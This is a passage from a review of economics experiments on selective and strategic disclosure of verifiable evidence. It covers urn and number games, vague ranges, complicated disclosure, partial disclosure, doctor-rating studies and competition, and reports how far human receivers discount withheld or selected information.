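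Selection therefore hurts receivers even if they are fully rational. In the number game, a sender with a 5 can prove it, but in the urn game no set of balls proves that the urn is red. This is why the urn game also has equilibria in which senders communicate nothing. Farina and colleagues exclude these by assuming that receivers guess higher when they see better balls. In their data, this held for 90 percent of the pairs of messages they could rank.

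### What senders showed

In the next table, an A counts as 4, a B as 3, a C as 2, and a D or a missing ball as 1. A sender who disclosed K balls at random would average 2.5.

| Version | Share of K balls shown | Share predicted | Average grade shown | Grade predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 66% | 78–100% | 2.31 | 2.57 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 100% | 100% | 3.63 | 3.83 |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 100% | 100% | 3.61 | 4.00 |
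| K = 3, N = 3 | 63% | 73–100% | 2.27 | 2.52 |
| K = 3, N = 10 | 95% | 99–100% | 3.24 | 3.52 |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 97% | 100% | 3.54 | 3.98 |

The predicted shares are ranges because a receiver who reasons correctly treats a missing ball as a D, so showing a D and hiding it have the same effect. Without a surplus of balls, senders hid about a third of what they could have shown, which is above the predicted range. With a surplus, they hid almost none of what they could have shown, and they showed mostly As. A quarter of all senders chose the best available balls in all of the last 15 rounds, and 56 percent did so in at least 80 percent of those rounds.

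The average grades still fell short of the prediction, largely because some senders declined to mislead. Farina and colleagues sorted senders into three groups by comparing the balls each sender showed with the best that sender could have shown, separately for red and yellow urns. The largest group in each version behaved much as the theory predicts. A smaller group showed its best balls when the urn was red but often its worst when the urn was yellow. These senders, whom Farina and colleagues call deception averse, made up 9 percent of senders when K was 3 and N was 10, 17 percent when N was 50, and 18 percent when both K and N were 1. The rest fell into a mixed group that is harder to interpret.

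Deception-averse senders earned less than the largest group of senders. With three balls chosen from ten, they averaged 32 points a round and the largest group averaged 60, a difference of about 34 cents. With 50 balls, the difference was 14 points, or 17 cents. The grouping is based only on what senders did, so some of the deception-averse senders may not have understood that a high guess paid them whatever the color. But they showed their best balls when the urn was red, so they were not choosing at random.

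Because these senders treated red and yellow urns differently, messages carried more information than the theory predicts, especially when N was 50. Earlier disclosure experiments could not have found this, because the theory predicted full disclosure in them, and honest senders cannot reveal more than that. In the number game, one in nine of the senders who held a 1 reported it, and they may have had the same motive.

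### How far receivers allowed for selection

Receivers understood that an A meant less when it came from a large pool. When K was 1, their average guess after an A was 0.82 if the sender had one ball and 0.64 if he had 50. The first figure is exactly what the proportions in the urns imply, but the second is well above the theoretical 0.50.

However, 0.50 is too strict a standard, because it is the right guess only if every sender with a yellow urn who has an A shows it. If one such sender in five doesn't, the probability of red after an A is about 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8), or 0.56. Farina and colleagues used regressions to estimate the best guess given what senders actually did, and got roughly 0.55 for an A chosen from 50 balls. Receivers were therefore about 9 points too optimistic, rather than 14.

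The regressions compare guesses about messages with the same average grade. The table shows how far receivers lowered their guesses when the sender had a surplus of balls, and how far they should have lowered them given senders' behavior. The last column is calculated from these figures.

| Change in N | Actual reduction, in points | Best reduction, in points | Share made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (K = 1) | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
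| 1 to 50 (K = 1) | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| 3 to 10 (K = 3) | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| 3 to 50 (K = 3) | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

These shares resemble the 60 percent of the warranted discount in the number game, but their baseline is the guesses in the version without a surplus rather than the prior mean. Those guesses were not perfect either, and the shares rest on the assumption that each extra grade point moves guesses by the same amount.

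The response gap, which is positive when receivers are too optimistic, allows a more direct comparison of selection with concealment. In points out of 100, the average gaps were:

| Version | All messages | K balls shown | No balls shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1, N = 1 | 6.6 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| K = 3, N = 3 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 14.6 |
| K = 1, N = 10 | 11.7 | 11.6 | too few |
| K = 1, N = 50 | 10.0 | 10.1 | too few |
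| K = 3, N = 10 | 5.3 | 4.7 | too few |
| K = 3, N = 50 | 12.1 | 11.3 | too few |

The gaps of −3.3 and 4.7 are not significantly different from zero. In the top two rows, receivers did better when the sender showed all his balls than when he showed none. In the bottom four rows, every full set of K balls came from a larger pool, and receivers' errors after seeing a full set were mostly about as large as after silence. When the three balls were chosen from ten, however, errors after a full set were significantly smaller than after silence with three balls.

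Receivers were also 5 points too optimistic about a single ball that the sender had not picked from a larger set, so some of their error about selected balls must have a cause other than the sender's selection, such as confusion. Comparing messages with the same grade removes part of this problem. In those comparisons, a surplus of balls raised the response gap by 6 to 15 points.

Farina and colleagues conclude that selection does more damage overall than concealment, because receivers make similar errors about both but see selected evidence far more often. The case is clear when K is 1. Only a third of messages were silent when the sender had one ball, whereas nearly every message was selected when he had ten or 50. The case is weaker when K is 3, because the average gap was no larger when the sender had ten balls than when he had three. Even with three balls, 71 percent of messages left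 out at least one, so concealment was not rare. How often each distortion occurs also depends on the N and K an experimenter picks.

Receivers were too optimistic, and they also learned less from the messages than they could have, as measured by the correlation between the urn's color and their guesses. With three balls chosen from 50, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.22. Deception-averse senders put enough useful information into their messages that a receiver who interpreted senders' actual behavior correctly would have achieved 0.39. Actual receivers achieved 0.15, so they mostly failed to use that information.

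These errors persisted after fifteen rounds of feedback, although feedback nearly eliminated over-guessing in the number game. One likely reason is that the feedback was less precise. Receivers in the number game learned exactly how far off they were, whereas a receiver who guesses 0.64 when the best guess is 0.55 learns only whether the urn was red or yellow. Both colors come up often at those odds, so she would need many rounds to detect her error of 9 percentage points.

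### Rules against hiding and rules against choosing

Requiring senders to show K balls would change almost nothing when N is large, because they already do so. It might not help much even when the sender has one ball. When Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for that version, the correlation between color and guess stayed at 0.32 if receivers interpreted balls as before, and rose to 0.34 if they interpreted them correctly on average. The rule stops some senders from hiding bad balls, but it also forces deception-averse senders with yellow urns to show an A they would have withheld.

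A regulator could instead reduce N by specifying which facts the sender must report, as when a recruiter asks about particular jobs. But a smaller N can make messages less informative. When K was 3, senders' messages were less informative with an N of 3 than with an N of 10.

Another option is to raise K, for instance by asking for two letters of recommendation instead of one. With 10 balls in the pool, raising K from 1 to 3 increased the correlation between color and guess from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, where a sender who picks three still has almost complete freedom to choose, the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.15, though the change was not statistically significant. Farina and colleagues describe a higher K as always beneficial to receivers, but their data support this only for the smaller pool.

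### Strategic and random selection

Researchers can also test whether receivers understand selection by holding the amount of evidence fixed and changing only how the sender picks it. According to Farina and colleagues, *Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction* (Brown and Fragiadakis, 2019) did this by comparing strategically selected evidence with randomly selected evidence. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison. The figures here come from the 2019 working paper by Degan and colleagues.

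In their game, two bins each hold 50 balls of a single color, red or blue with equal probability. A project is worth one point for every red ball, so it is worth 0, 50 or 100 points. The sender picks a bin, and the computer shows its color to both players. The receiver then chooses between the project and a sure payment of 10, 40 or 70 points. The sender gains only if the receiver takes the project. In the first 30 rounds, the sender picks blindly. In the next 30, he first sees the color of one bin in private, so he can show that bin if it is red and the other if it is blue.

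When the sender picks blindly, the second bin is equally likely to be either color, so the project is worth 75 points on average after red and 25 after blue. When he looks first and plays this strategy, he shows red unless both bins are blue. Three of the four equally likely combinations produce red, and they are worth 100, 50 and 50 points, or 67 on average. The project is worth nothing after blue.

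The sender's private look should therefore make the receiver stop taking the project in two cases: after red when the sure payment is 70, and after blue when it is 10. The table shows how often receivers took the project.

| Evidence and sure payment | Human sender, blind | Human sender, informed | Computer sender, blind | Computer sender, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 70 points | 51% | 46% | 65% | 46% |
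| Blue, 10 points | 60% | 43% | 88% | 37% |

Acceptance fell in every row, but by far less than a drop from 100 percent to zero. Part of the shortfall with human senders was not a mistake by receivers, because senders followed the best strategy only 84 percent of the time, so blue sometimes appeared when the other bin was red. At that rate, a project with blue evidence was worth about 12 points on average, slightly more than the sure 10. Degan and colleagues compare receivers with the equilibrium in which senders always follow the best strategy, which makes the 43 percent look more naive than they were.

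The computer sender provides the better test because it always followed the strategy. In more than a third of decisions after blue evidence, receivers still gave up 10 points for a project that was certain to be worth nothing. Kindness to the sender cannot explain this, because no person played that role. The decision after red is less informative, since accepting and refusing differed by only a few points and receivers were already divided when the sender picked blindly.

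The samples were small, with 18 receivers facing people and 18 facing the computer. The blind rounds always came first, so practice may account for some of the change. The results are better evidence that receivers react in the right direction than of how much they react. Their weak reaction helped senders. In theory, private information hurts the sender when the sure payment is 10 or 70, because a rational receiver becomes too suspicious, but in the experiment it helped the sender at every payment level.

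### Selection neglect when nobody is persuading

People might take selected facts at face value because they misjudge the sender's motives, or because they do not think about the facts they cannot see. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, separated these explanations by using a computer instead of a human sender. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers that the computer had drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added others at random to make three. Participants were told this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

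In one task the first number was 150, and a participant who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. The computer left out a 50 and a 90. The four visible numbers average 130. A participant who remembers the rule knows that both missing numbers are below 100 and should expect them to average 70, which makes the best estimate 110. The average estimate was 119, about halfway between 110 and 130. A control group had the same information in visible form, because they saw the same four numbers and a 70 in place of each missing one. Their average estimate was 110.

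Across all eight tasks, people who had to infer the missing numbers erred, relative to the control group, by about 0.4 to 0.6 of the distance between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers. Feedback on six earlier tasks did not reduce the error. As in the number game, the average combines different kinds of people. By Enke's standard, 53 percent of participants used a consistent method, and 87 percent of those either made the full correction or made none. Many participants therefore fit neither description.

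Enke then tested whether participants found the correction too difficult or never thought of it. In one variant, the computer chose the visible numbers at random, so there was no bias to correct. Participants saw four of eight numbers and only had to assume that the other four averaged 100. Many still averaged only the numbers on the screen, at about the same rate as before. Other variants made the arithmetic easier without changing how easy the missing numbers were to infer, and the error fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on the same scale. An on-screen reminder to consider the missing numbers cut the error by about half. These results suggest that many participants did not think about the missing numbers.

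The same may be true of many receivers in the urn experiment. Farina and colleagues show that their response gaps fit a simple mixture in which some receivers reason correctly and the rest take the balls they see at face value and infer nothing from silence. They cannot tell from their data whether the naive receivers forgot the unseen balls or wrongly believed that the sender had picked at random, because both lead to the same guess. A reminder about missing evidence could help someone who forgot it, but someone who believes the sender picked at random needs to learn about the sender's motives.

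### When receivers do not know how much the sender left out

Participants in the urn, bin and number-averaging experiments knew how many facts there were. Farina and colleagues deliberately disclosed this number so that mistaken beliefs about it could not explain receivers' errors. A person reading an advertisement, however, rarely knows how many tests the company ran.

Suppose that K is 1 and a receiver thinks the sender is equally likely to have one ball or 50. The sender then shows an A. A sender with 50 balls almost always has an A to show, while a sender with one ball has an A only 27.5 percent of the time, so the probability that he has 50 balls rises from 50 to 78 percent. The correct guess about the urn is then 0.57. A receiver who overlooks that the A makes a large N more likely would average the correct answers for one ball and for 50, which are 0.82 and 0.50, and guess 0.66. Receivers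 made about two thirds of the adjustment when they knew that N was 50, and here they would also have to update their beliefs about N.

In an extension of their model, Farina and colleagues let N vary at random and show it only to the sender. Their main predictions about changes in N still hold in the simplest case, with two urns, two kinds of ball and K equal to 1. This result assumes that receivers reason correctly and know how likely each value of N is. No experiment described here tests what people do when they have to guess N.

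With rational receivers, this uncertainty can hurt the sender too. Lou (2023) models a sender who runs experiments privately and can verify each result he discloses, but cannot prove he has disclosed them all. He may hide every result after a certain point, but must disclose all those before it. In Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, the sender commits publicly to one experiment and can then run more in private. If receivers are sufficiently unsure how many more he can run, and he would gain from choosing among the results, he cannot do as well as if he could bind himself to the first experiment alone.

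Evidence from real markets is also harder to interpret when customers don't know how many results a company chose from. A customer who believes that a company ran one test, when it ran 50 and advertised the best, will overrate the product even if she fully understands why companies advertise good results. To distinguish this mistake about the number of tests from selection neglect, a researcher would have to ask customers how many tests they think the company ran.

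## Laboratory experiments with vague, complicated or partial disclosure

Senders often have options between telling everything and saying nothing. A college that ranks tenth can call itself a "top 10" college, a bank can disclose a fee deep in the small print, and a company with shops in two cities can report results for only one of them. Each statement is true and gives the receiver some information. That information could satisfy her, or it could make her more suspicious, because a gap is easy to notice next to a disclosed fact.

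### True ranges instead of exact numbers

In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) had 158 people in Munich play the number game with secret numbers from 0 to 5. Participants kept the same role for 15 rounds and learned the true number and the guess after each round. In the precise version, the sender could report the exact number or stay silent. In the flexible version, the sender could also report any range that contained the number, so a sender with a 2 might report "2 to 5".

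A skeptical receiver should take "2 to 5" to mean 2, because a sender with a 3 would have reported "3 to 5". Grossman's buyers take "at least six apples" to mean six for the same reason. The correct guess is always the lowest value in the range, and silence amounts to the widest range, 0 to 5. If receivers understand this, they learn the exact number whether or not the rules allow ranges.

A naive receiver guesses the middle of the range, which is 3.5 for "2 to 5". A sender with a 2 therefore gets a higher guess by reporting this range than by staying silent, which would lead her to guess 2.5. Even a sender with a 4 gains by reporting "4 to 5", though he would lose by staying silent. Senders who want to exploit naive receivers should report a range from their own number up to 5.

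A ban on ranges has a drawback, because some senders who would have reported a range will say nothing instead. The table shows the average miss, in points, if senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent under the ban. The figures follow from the model that Deversi and colleagues used.

| | Ranges allowed | Exact numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Naive receiver | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| Skeptical receiver | 0 | 0.17 |
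| Average if 40 percent are naive | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The ban helps naive receivers but slightly hurts skeptical ones, who can no longer tell a 0 from a 1. Deversi and colleagues prove that in their model the gain outweighs the loss regardless of the share of receivers who are naive. When most receivers are skeptical, nearly all senders report their exact number even without the ban, so skeptical receivers lose very little from it.

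Real senders used ranges much as the model predicts. Senders with a 2, 3 or 4 most often reported a range from their own number to 5, while those with a 1 more often stayed silent. Senders disclosed something in 75 percent of rounds in the flexible version and 52 percent in the precise version.

To compare ranges of different widths, Deversi and colleagues recorded where each guess fell in the range, from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. A naive guess is at the midpoint, 0.5. In the flexible version, guesses after a range or silence averaged 0.25, and the true numbers averaged 0.13. In the precise version, guesses after silence averaged 0.33 and the true numbers 0.25. Measured from the midpoint instead of the prior mean, receivers' discounts were about 0.68 of the warranted size in both versions, so receivers allowed for vagueness about as well as for silence.

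Guesses in the flexible version clustered at the bottom of the range and exactly in the middle. Deversi and colleagues classify 57 percent of receivers as sophisticated because they chose the midpoint less than 15 percent of the time when the sender did not give an exact number. The other 43 percent were not all thoroughly naive, since choosing the midpoint even one time in five put a receiver in that group.

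The experiment gives only qualified support for banning ranges. Across all rounds, receivers' guesses were 0.06 points closer to the truth in the precise version, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 70 percent of rounds in which senders behaved as the model predicts, the difference was 0.16 points and significant. Deversi and colleagues argue that these rounds better represent firms, which have more experience and more at stake, but they say they formed the explanation behind this restriction after the fact. Much of the gap between the two results comes from 12 rounds in which a sender with a 5 said nothing, 11 of them in the precise version.

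The result for naive receivers holds when all senders are included. These receivers' guesses were off by 0.25 points less when senders had to be exact. Receivers were classified using the same guesses that measure the outcome, but naive receivers also did significantly better under most of the alternative classifications that Deversi and colleagues tried, which included one based on school mathematics grades.

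Some organizations already impose such a rule. Stiftung Warentest, a German product-testing organization, does not let a company advertise a verdict such as "very good" without also giving the exact mark.

In both versions, receivers overestimated the numbers less with experience, but they still overestimated them at the end. Between the first five rounds and the last five, the average position of guesses fell from 0.32 to 0.19 in the flexible version and from 0.38 to 0.27 in the precise one.

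### When senders do not all want a high guess

Receivers can safely assume the lowest value only because every sender wants a high guess. Suppose instead that job applicants have experience levels of 1, 2 or 3, and that 1s and 3s both want the employer to think they are 2s. An applicant who reports "2 or 3" must then be a 3, since a 2 would have reported "2". Instead of assuming the lowest level, the employer has to work out which applicant would gain from being vague.

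Sometimes the receiver has no safe guess, meaning one that no other type of sender would want her to make. Suppose a 1 wants to pass for a 2, a 2 for a 3, and a 3 for a 1. If the report is "1, 2 or 3", then whichever number she guesses, some other type would have sent that report to obtain that guess. Game theorists call these incentives cyclic. In the number game the incentives are acyclic, and a guess of 1 is safe because nobody wants to pass for a 1.

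Hagenbach and Perez (2018), in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, compared acyclic and cyclic games. Senders disclosed fully when they wanted the receiver to know the truth and were vague when they did not. Receivers did better in acyclic games, and senders did better in cyclic ones. In an earlier conference abstract, *An experimental investigation of communication with evidence*, they reported that receivers in acyclic games tended to be skeptical of vague messages and became more skeptical over time.

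Hagenbach and Perez found that most behavior fitted a model in which players rule out plainly inferior moves, then rule out moves that make sense only against those, and so on. Such players can work out that they should be skeptical without already knowing how their opponents behave. But this reasoning needs a starting point, such as a type that nobody wants to imitate, and a shopper who is unsure what a seller wants her to believe may not find one.

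### True numbers that are hard to work out

Disclosure laws often require the sender to reveal a fact but let them choose how to present it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), who devised the number game, studied this case in *Complex Disclosure*. The sender in their experiment had to reveal a secret number from 1 to 10, but could show it as a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. Players switched roles at random and learned the true number after every round.

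Senders used strings of more than five numbers over half the time. As the rounds went on, they increasingly used short strings or a single number for an 8 or higher, and strings of 15 or more numbers for a 3 or lower. For numbers in between, they used such long strings about a third of the time. Using long strings for low or middling numbers was profitable because receivers then guessed too high. They still did so in the second half of the session, whereas feedback had nearly eliminated over-guessing after silence.

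A receiver may guess too high because she makes a mistake in adding, or because she does not consider why the sender made her add. If she knows that her addition is unreliable, she should shift her guess toward the low numbers that senders usually hide in long strings. For example, if those numbers average 3 and she gets a total of 6 that deserves only half the weight, her best guess is 4.5.

A receiver who is naive about senders thinks they are equally likely to use a long string for any number, so she moves her guess toward the overall mean of 5.5 and guesses 5.75. A receiver who understands senders but is overconfident in her arithmetic makes a different mistake but guesses almost the same number, close to 6.

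Jin and colleagues measured addition errors separately, in a test where participants summed long strings of numbers without a sender. They then calculated what receivers would guess if they made these errors but otherwise reasoned perfectly. These predicted guesses did not reproduce the over-guessing of middling numbers, so poor arithmetic alone cannot explain it. The predictions became accurate when Jin and colleagues assumed either that all receivers were fully naive about senders or that they were overconfident about their arithmetic.

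To choose between these explanations, Jin and colleagues asked participants about senders' behavior and about their own ability. Participants knew that senders used complexity to hide bad news, but they overrated their own arithmetic. In 2018 the researchers therefore attributed the mistakes to overconfidence, but in the abstract of the journal version of *Complex Disclosure* they say that either overconfidence or naivety could be responsible. The more cautious conclusion seems right, because someone can correctly describe how senders behave and still not use that knowledge when guessing.

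Overconfidence would help explain why feedback had so little effect. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that people give too little weight to bad news about their own ability. A receiver who learns that her guess was too high may also blame a mistake in adding the numbers that round, which she couldn't do if the sender had stayed silent and given her nothing to add.

### One fact shown and another missing

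In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) tested whether receivers are more suspicious of a missing fact when the sender has disclosed another one. Half of their 120 participants at the University of Maryland played the usual number game. The other half played with two secret numbers, each drawn independently from 1 to 5. The sender could report both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number. Everyone kept the same role for 50 rounds without feedback.

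Suppose the sender reports that one of his two numbers is a 2 and leaves out the other. Because he chose which number to show, the receiver can learn something about the missing one from the 2, unless she treats the numbers as unrelated. If he showed the higher one, the three equally likely draws are a 1 and a 2, a 2 and a 1, and two 2s, so the missing number averages 1.33. But a sender with two 2s would rather report both than have her guess 1.33 for one of them, so the missing number should be a 1.

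Senders' behavior mostly justified the first step. They reported exactly one number in 37 percent of rounds, and in 87 percent of those cases the hidden number was no higher than the one they showed. Yet receivers who saw only a 2 expected the missing number to be 2.33 on average. That figure is based on few observations, but it is consistent with the broader pattern. Receivers expected a missing number to average 2.44 when they saw the other one and 2.36 when they saw neither, and the difference was not statistically significant.

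Senders expected receivers to guess lower when one of the two numbers was missing (1.75) than when both were (1.97). Apparently because of this, they reported 51 percent of their 2s, compared with 29 percent in the one-number game. Receivers' guesses actually averaged 2.60 and 2.56, respectively, so senders disclosed more low numbers than was profitable. In the original number game, senders had predicted receivers' guesses accurately.

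Receivers with two numbers to guess were less skeptical than those with one, who guessed 2.25 when the number was not reported. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the two numbers as independent. That would explain why a reported number did not make them more suspicious, but not why they were less suspicious. Carelessness is probably not the reason, because their guesses about reported numbers were no worse. Some of the difference may be chance, since each version had only 30 receivers, and Farina and Leccese note that it is not significant in every specification. The evidence that receivers were no more suspicious is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were less so.

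### How the errors compare

The table gives the share of the warranted discount wherever it can be calculated from the published averages. One row for the original number game covers participants who had fixed roles and no feedback, and the other covers participants who had changing roles and feedback.

| Experiment | What the sender left open | Feedback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number game, first 15 rounds | The number | Yes | 0.73 |
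| Deversi and colleagues, precise | The number | Yes | 0.68 |
| Deversi and colleagues, flexible | The number, or its place in a range | Yes | 0.68 |
| Original number game, all rounds | The number | No | 0.60 |
| Farina and Leccese, one number | The number | No | 0.62 |
| Farina and Leccese, two numbers | Both numbers | No | 0.41 |
| Farina and Leccese, two numbers | One of the two | No | 0.34 |

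The three laboratories got similar results for plain silence after accounting for feedback, which makes comparisons within each study more credible. Vague ranges did not lower the share. They can still do more harm than silence, because a sender with a 3 or a 4 can profit from giving a range but would seldom profit from saying nothing. Partial disclosure had the lowest share, but nobody in that experiment received feedback, so it is unclear how long the error would last.

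There is no comparable figure for complicated disclosure, because a naive receiver's guess depends on how well she adds. Feedback reduced over-guessing after silence and after vague ranges, but long strings of numbers kept misleading receivers even when they saw the correct answer after every round.

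## Experimental conditions that raise or lower skepticism

Receivers can misjudge silence for at least three reasons. They may not notice that a fact is missing. They may notice but not work out why the sender withheld it. Or they may be able to work it out but dislike the conclusion. Pointing out the gap or the sender's motives may help in the first two cases, but it won't necessarily help someone who would rather not know. Experiments that change only one condition of the game can show which explanation is right.

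### Making the omission noticeable

In *Mind The (Information) Gap*, Sah and Read asked whether people distinguish withheld information from information missing by chance. In their first experiment, 493 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, imagined choosing a doctor. They saw four of a doctor's five patient ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the city average for all five. Some participants read that the researchers had removed the fifth rating at random, some that the doctor "did not provide" it, and some that the doctor "refused to provide" it.

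Participants guessed that a missing rating was 77.0 on average when it had been randomly removed, 75.9 when the doctor did not provide it, and 70.4 when the doctor had refused to provide it. The difference between the first two guesses was not statistically significant. Sah and Read treat the last two wordings as equivalent descriptions of deliberate silence, but only a refusal has to be deliberate, since a busy doctor could forget to provide a rating. The lower guess after a refusal may therefore reflect new information about the doctor's intentions as well as greater attention to the missing rating.

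A second experiment, with 1,104 participants, measured how much a doctor could gain by staying silent. Ratings for trustworthiness ran from 51 to 99. Some participants saw a rating of 52, 75 or 99, and the rest saw none. Sah and Read fitted a line to the answers of those who saw one:

stated chance of choosing the doctor (out of 100) = −4.55 + 0.84 × rating.

The researchers then calculated the rating at which a doctor would do equally well by disclosing or withholding it. Doctors with lower ratings do better by withholding theirs.

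| What the profile showed in place of the rating | Break-even rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even the word "trustworthiness" | 86.6 |
| The word "trustworthiness" and a blank | 83.4 |
| "Doctor did not provide" | 77.0 |
| "Doctor refused to provide" | 64.3 |

The top two figures are probably too high. Participants who saw a rating of 75 were about as willing to choose the doctor as those who saw nothing or a blank, which suggests that the break-even rating is nearer 75. The estimates differ from this because they come from a straight line fitted to only three disclosed ratings. The order of the rows is still clear, and even with the bluntest wording, a doctor with a low rating did better by not disclosing it. Participants reported a 49 percent chance of choosing a doctor who refused to disclose, compared with 35 percent for a doctor who disclosed a rating of 52.

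The doctor was fictional, so the guesses can't be compared with a true average. A rough substitute is the average rating of the doctors who would refuse if they knew how patients react. If ratings were spread evenly from 51 to 99, doctors below 64 would refuse, and their ratings would average about 58. Participants guessed 67 after a refusal, so they lowered their guesses by roughly 44 percent as much as was warranted.

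Noticing that a rating was missing did not make participants fully skeptical. Half of those who saw no trustworthiness rating had to estimate it before saying whether they would choose the doctor. Even those with no trustworthiness row learned from this question that such a rating existed, but answering it did not significantly reduce their willingness to choose the doctor.

Sah and Read next asked 709 people to consider why a doctor's satisfaction rating, from one to five stars, might be missing. Half explained the possible reasons and named the lowest rating the doctor would post before they judged the doctor, while the other half answered these questions last. When the doctor "did not provide" the rating, considering the reasons beforehand lowered the stated chance of choosing the doctor from 42 to 36 percent and the average guess of the rating from 2.73 to 2.57 stars. When the doctor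 "declined to provide" it, the questions had no significant effect, and both figures rose slightly.

In their explanations, 86 percent of participants said the doctor had withheld the rating on purpose, and three quarters of those suspected it was unflattering. Only one person in 709 concluded that it was probably one star. On average, participants thought the doctor would withhold any rating below 3.24 stars. That means withholding one, two and three stars, which would average two if all ratings were equally common, but participants guessed about 2.6. They may have assumed that low ratings are rare. If not, their guesses were too high given what they believed the doctor would withhold.

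In a fourth experiment, 117 students compared four doctors' profiles. One doctor had a strong conflict of interest and a trustworthiness rating of 50 on a scale from 30 to 90. Students put their chance of choosing this doctor at 45 percent when the profile disclosed both facts and at 48 percent when it said that the doctor "declined to disclose" them, not a significant difference. Sah and Read conclude that students assumed the worst. This conclusion goes beyond the data because the hidden rating was not the worst possible and groups of about 30 students are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

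### A familiar setting and a partner to consult

Players of the number game face an unfamiliar task alone, whereas a diner knows what a hygiene rating is and can ask a friend. In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth tested whether these differences matter. At the University of Nottingham, 303 people played a version of the game with one sender and two receivers, keeping their roles for 30 rounds and getting no feedback. In the consultation version, the receivers could chat on screen for up to a minute before each entered a guess. In the restaurant version, the instructions described a restaurant owner, two customers and a food hygiene rating, and included a picture of a rating card.

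The last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Baseline | Consultation | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess after silence | 2.26 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| True average of withheld numbers | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Share of the warranted discount | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The computer happened to draw low numbers slightly more often than expected, which receivers could not have known. Correcting for this raises the shares to 0.76, 0.79 and 0.71 but does not change their order.

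Neither consultation nor the restaurant setting had a significant effect on guesses. The estimates make it unlikely that consultation lowered guesses by much more than 0.2 points. They are less conclusive about the restaurant setting, where a reduction of 0.3 points, as large as the entire baseline error, is just within the margin of error.

Consultation may have done so little because receivers rarely discussed why the sender stayed silent. They chatted in 53 percent of the cases of silence, but only 3 percent of all messages offered a plausible reason for it, such as that the sender would have revealed a 3, 4 or 5. Nearly two thirds of messages were greetings or had nothing to do with the game. Pairs that wrote more about the sender's behavior guessed lower, though they may have been more skeptical to begin with. Montero and Sheth add that advice works best when one person can show the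 other that an answer is right, which neither receiver could do without feedback.

Senders expected the restaurant setting to make customers suspicious. They predicted an average guess of 1.89 after silence, compared with 2.29 in the baseline, but receivers' actual guesses were almost the same in both settings. Montero and Sheth suggest that the neutral instructions had already made the conflict of interest clear.

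### More disclosure without more skepticism

Competition could make receivers more skeptical, since a silent sender may look worse beside one who discloses. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, compared the usual game with one in which a receiver saw two senders' decisions side by side. The receiver guessed both numbers and then chose the sender she preferred. The computer picked that sender 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent of the time. It paid the sender it picked according to the receiver's guess and paid the other nothing. The receiver's pay depended on how accurately she had guessed the picked sender's number.

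With competition, senders reported 41 percent of their 2s, up from 25 percent without it, and 85 percent of their 3s, up from 71 percent. The average withheld number fell from 1.85 to 1.62. Receivers barely responded. Their average guess after silence fell from 2.29 to 2.23, which was not a significant change. Their response gap therefore grew from 0.44 to 0.62, and their share of the warranted discount fell from 0.62 to 0.55. They still earned more, mainly because senders stayed silent less often. When one sender stayed silent, receivers' guesses about his number did not depend significantly on whether his rival had disclosed.

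The payment rule explains much of the extra disclosure, because a receiver who wants an accurate guess prefers any sender whose number she knows. When one sender had disclosed a 2 and the other was silent, receivers chose the sender with the 2 in 74 of 78 cases, although they believed that silent senders held slightly more than 2 on average. A shopper with the same belief who cares about quality rather than accuracy would choose the silent seller, so a seller with a 2 would have less reason to disclose when competing for such shoppers.

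In *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition* (Penczynski and Zhang, 2017), buyers bid for a product after seeing evidence the sellers had chosen to show them. According to Sheth, competing sellers also disclosed more in this experiment, but buyers did not adjust their bids for this selection and ended up no better off. These buyers needed to discount the evidence, whereas Sheth's receivers could copy a disclosed number. Competition thus helps naive receivers most when they can take what is disclosed at face value.

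Disclosure can also rise because senders reason better. In *Information unraveling and limited depth of reasoning*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) varied whether senders moved simultaneously or, in effect, one after another, and whether disclosure was cheap or expensive. Sequential moves and low costs each increased disclosure, and together they produced almost full disclosure.

In the number game, each change simplifies a sender's task. When everyone decides at once, the holder of a 2 has to foresee that holders of a 5, a 4 and a 3 will all report. If she can watch them report first, she only needs to see that she is now among the worst. Reporting costs can add steps to this reasoning. If all senders are silent and receivers guess 3, the holder of a 4 gains one point by reporting, which covers a cost of 0.75 points but not 1.25. At the higher cost, she reports only if she foresees that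 holders of a 5 will report, which lowers the guess after silence to 2.5.

Benndorf and colleagues found that a level-k model, which describes how far senders think ahead, fits these results well. This does not show that receivers became more skeptical. Senders also made mistakes in Nottingham, where those holding a 3 in the baseline stayed silent 37 percent of the time even though receivers guessed only 2.26 after silence. Montero and Sheth estimate that senders there were further from their best strategy than receivers were.

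### Unwelcome conclusions

In the number game, the receiver has no reason to hope for a high number. But people do hope for good news about their own health or ability, and this could affect how they interpret a vague statement. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested this online with 464 people in Berlin. Everyone first took an intelligence test. Then, in each of ten rounds without feedback, a sender saw a rank from 1 to 5 and sent the receiver a range containing it, such as "1 to 3". The receiver earned more the closer her guess was to the true rank.

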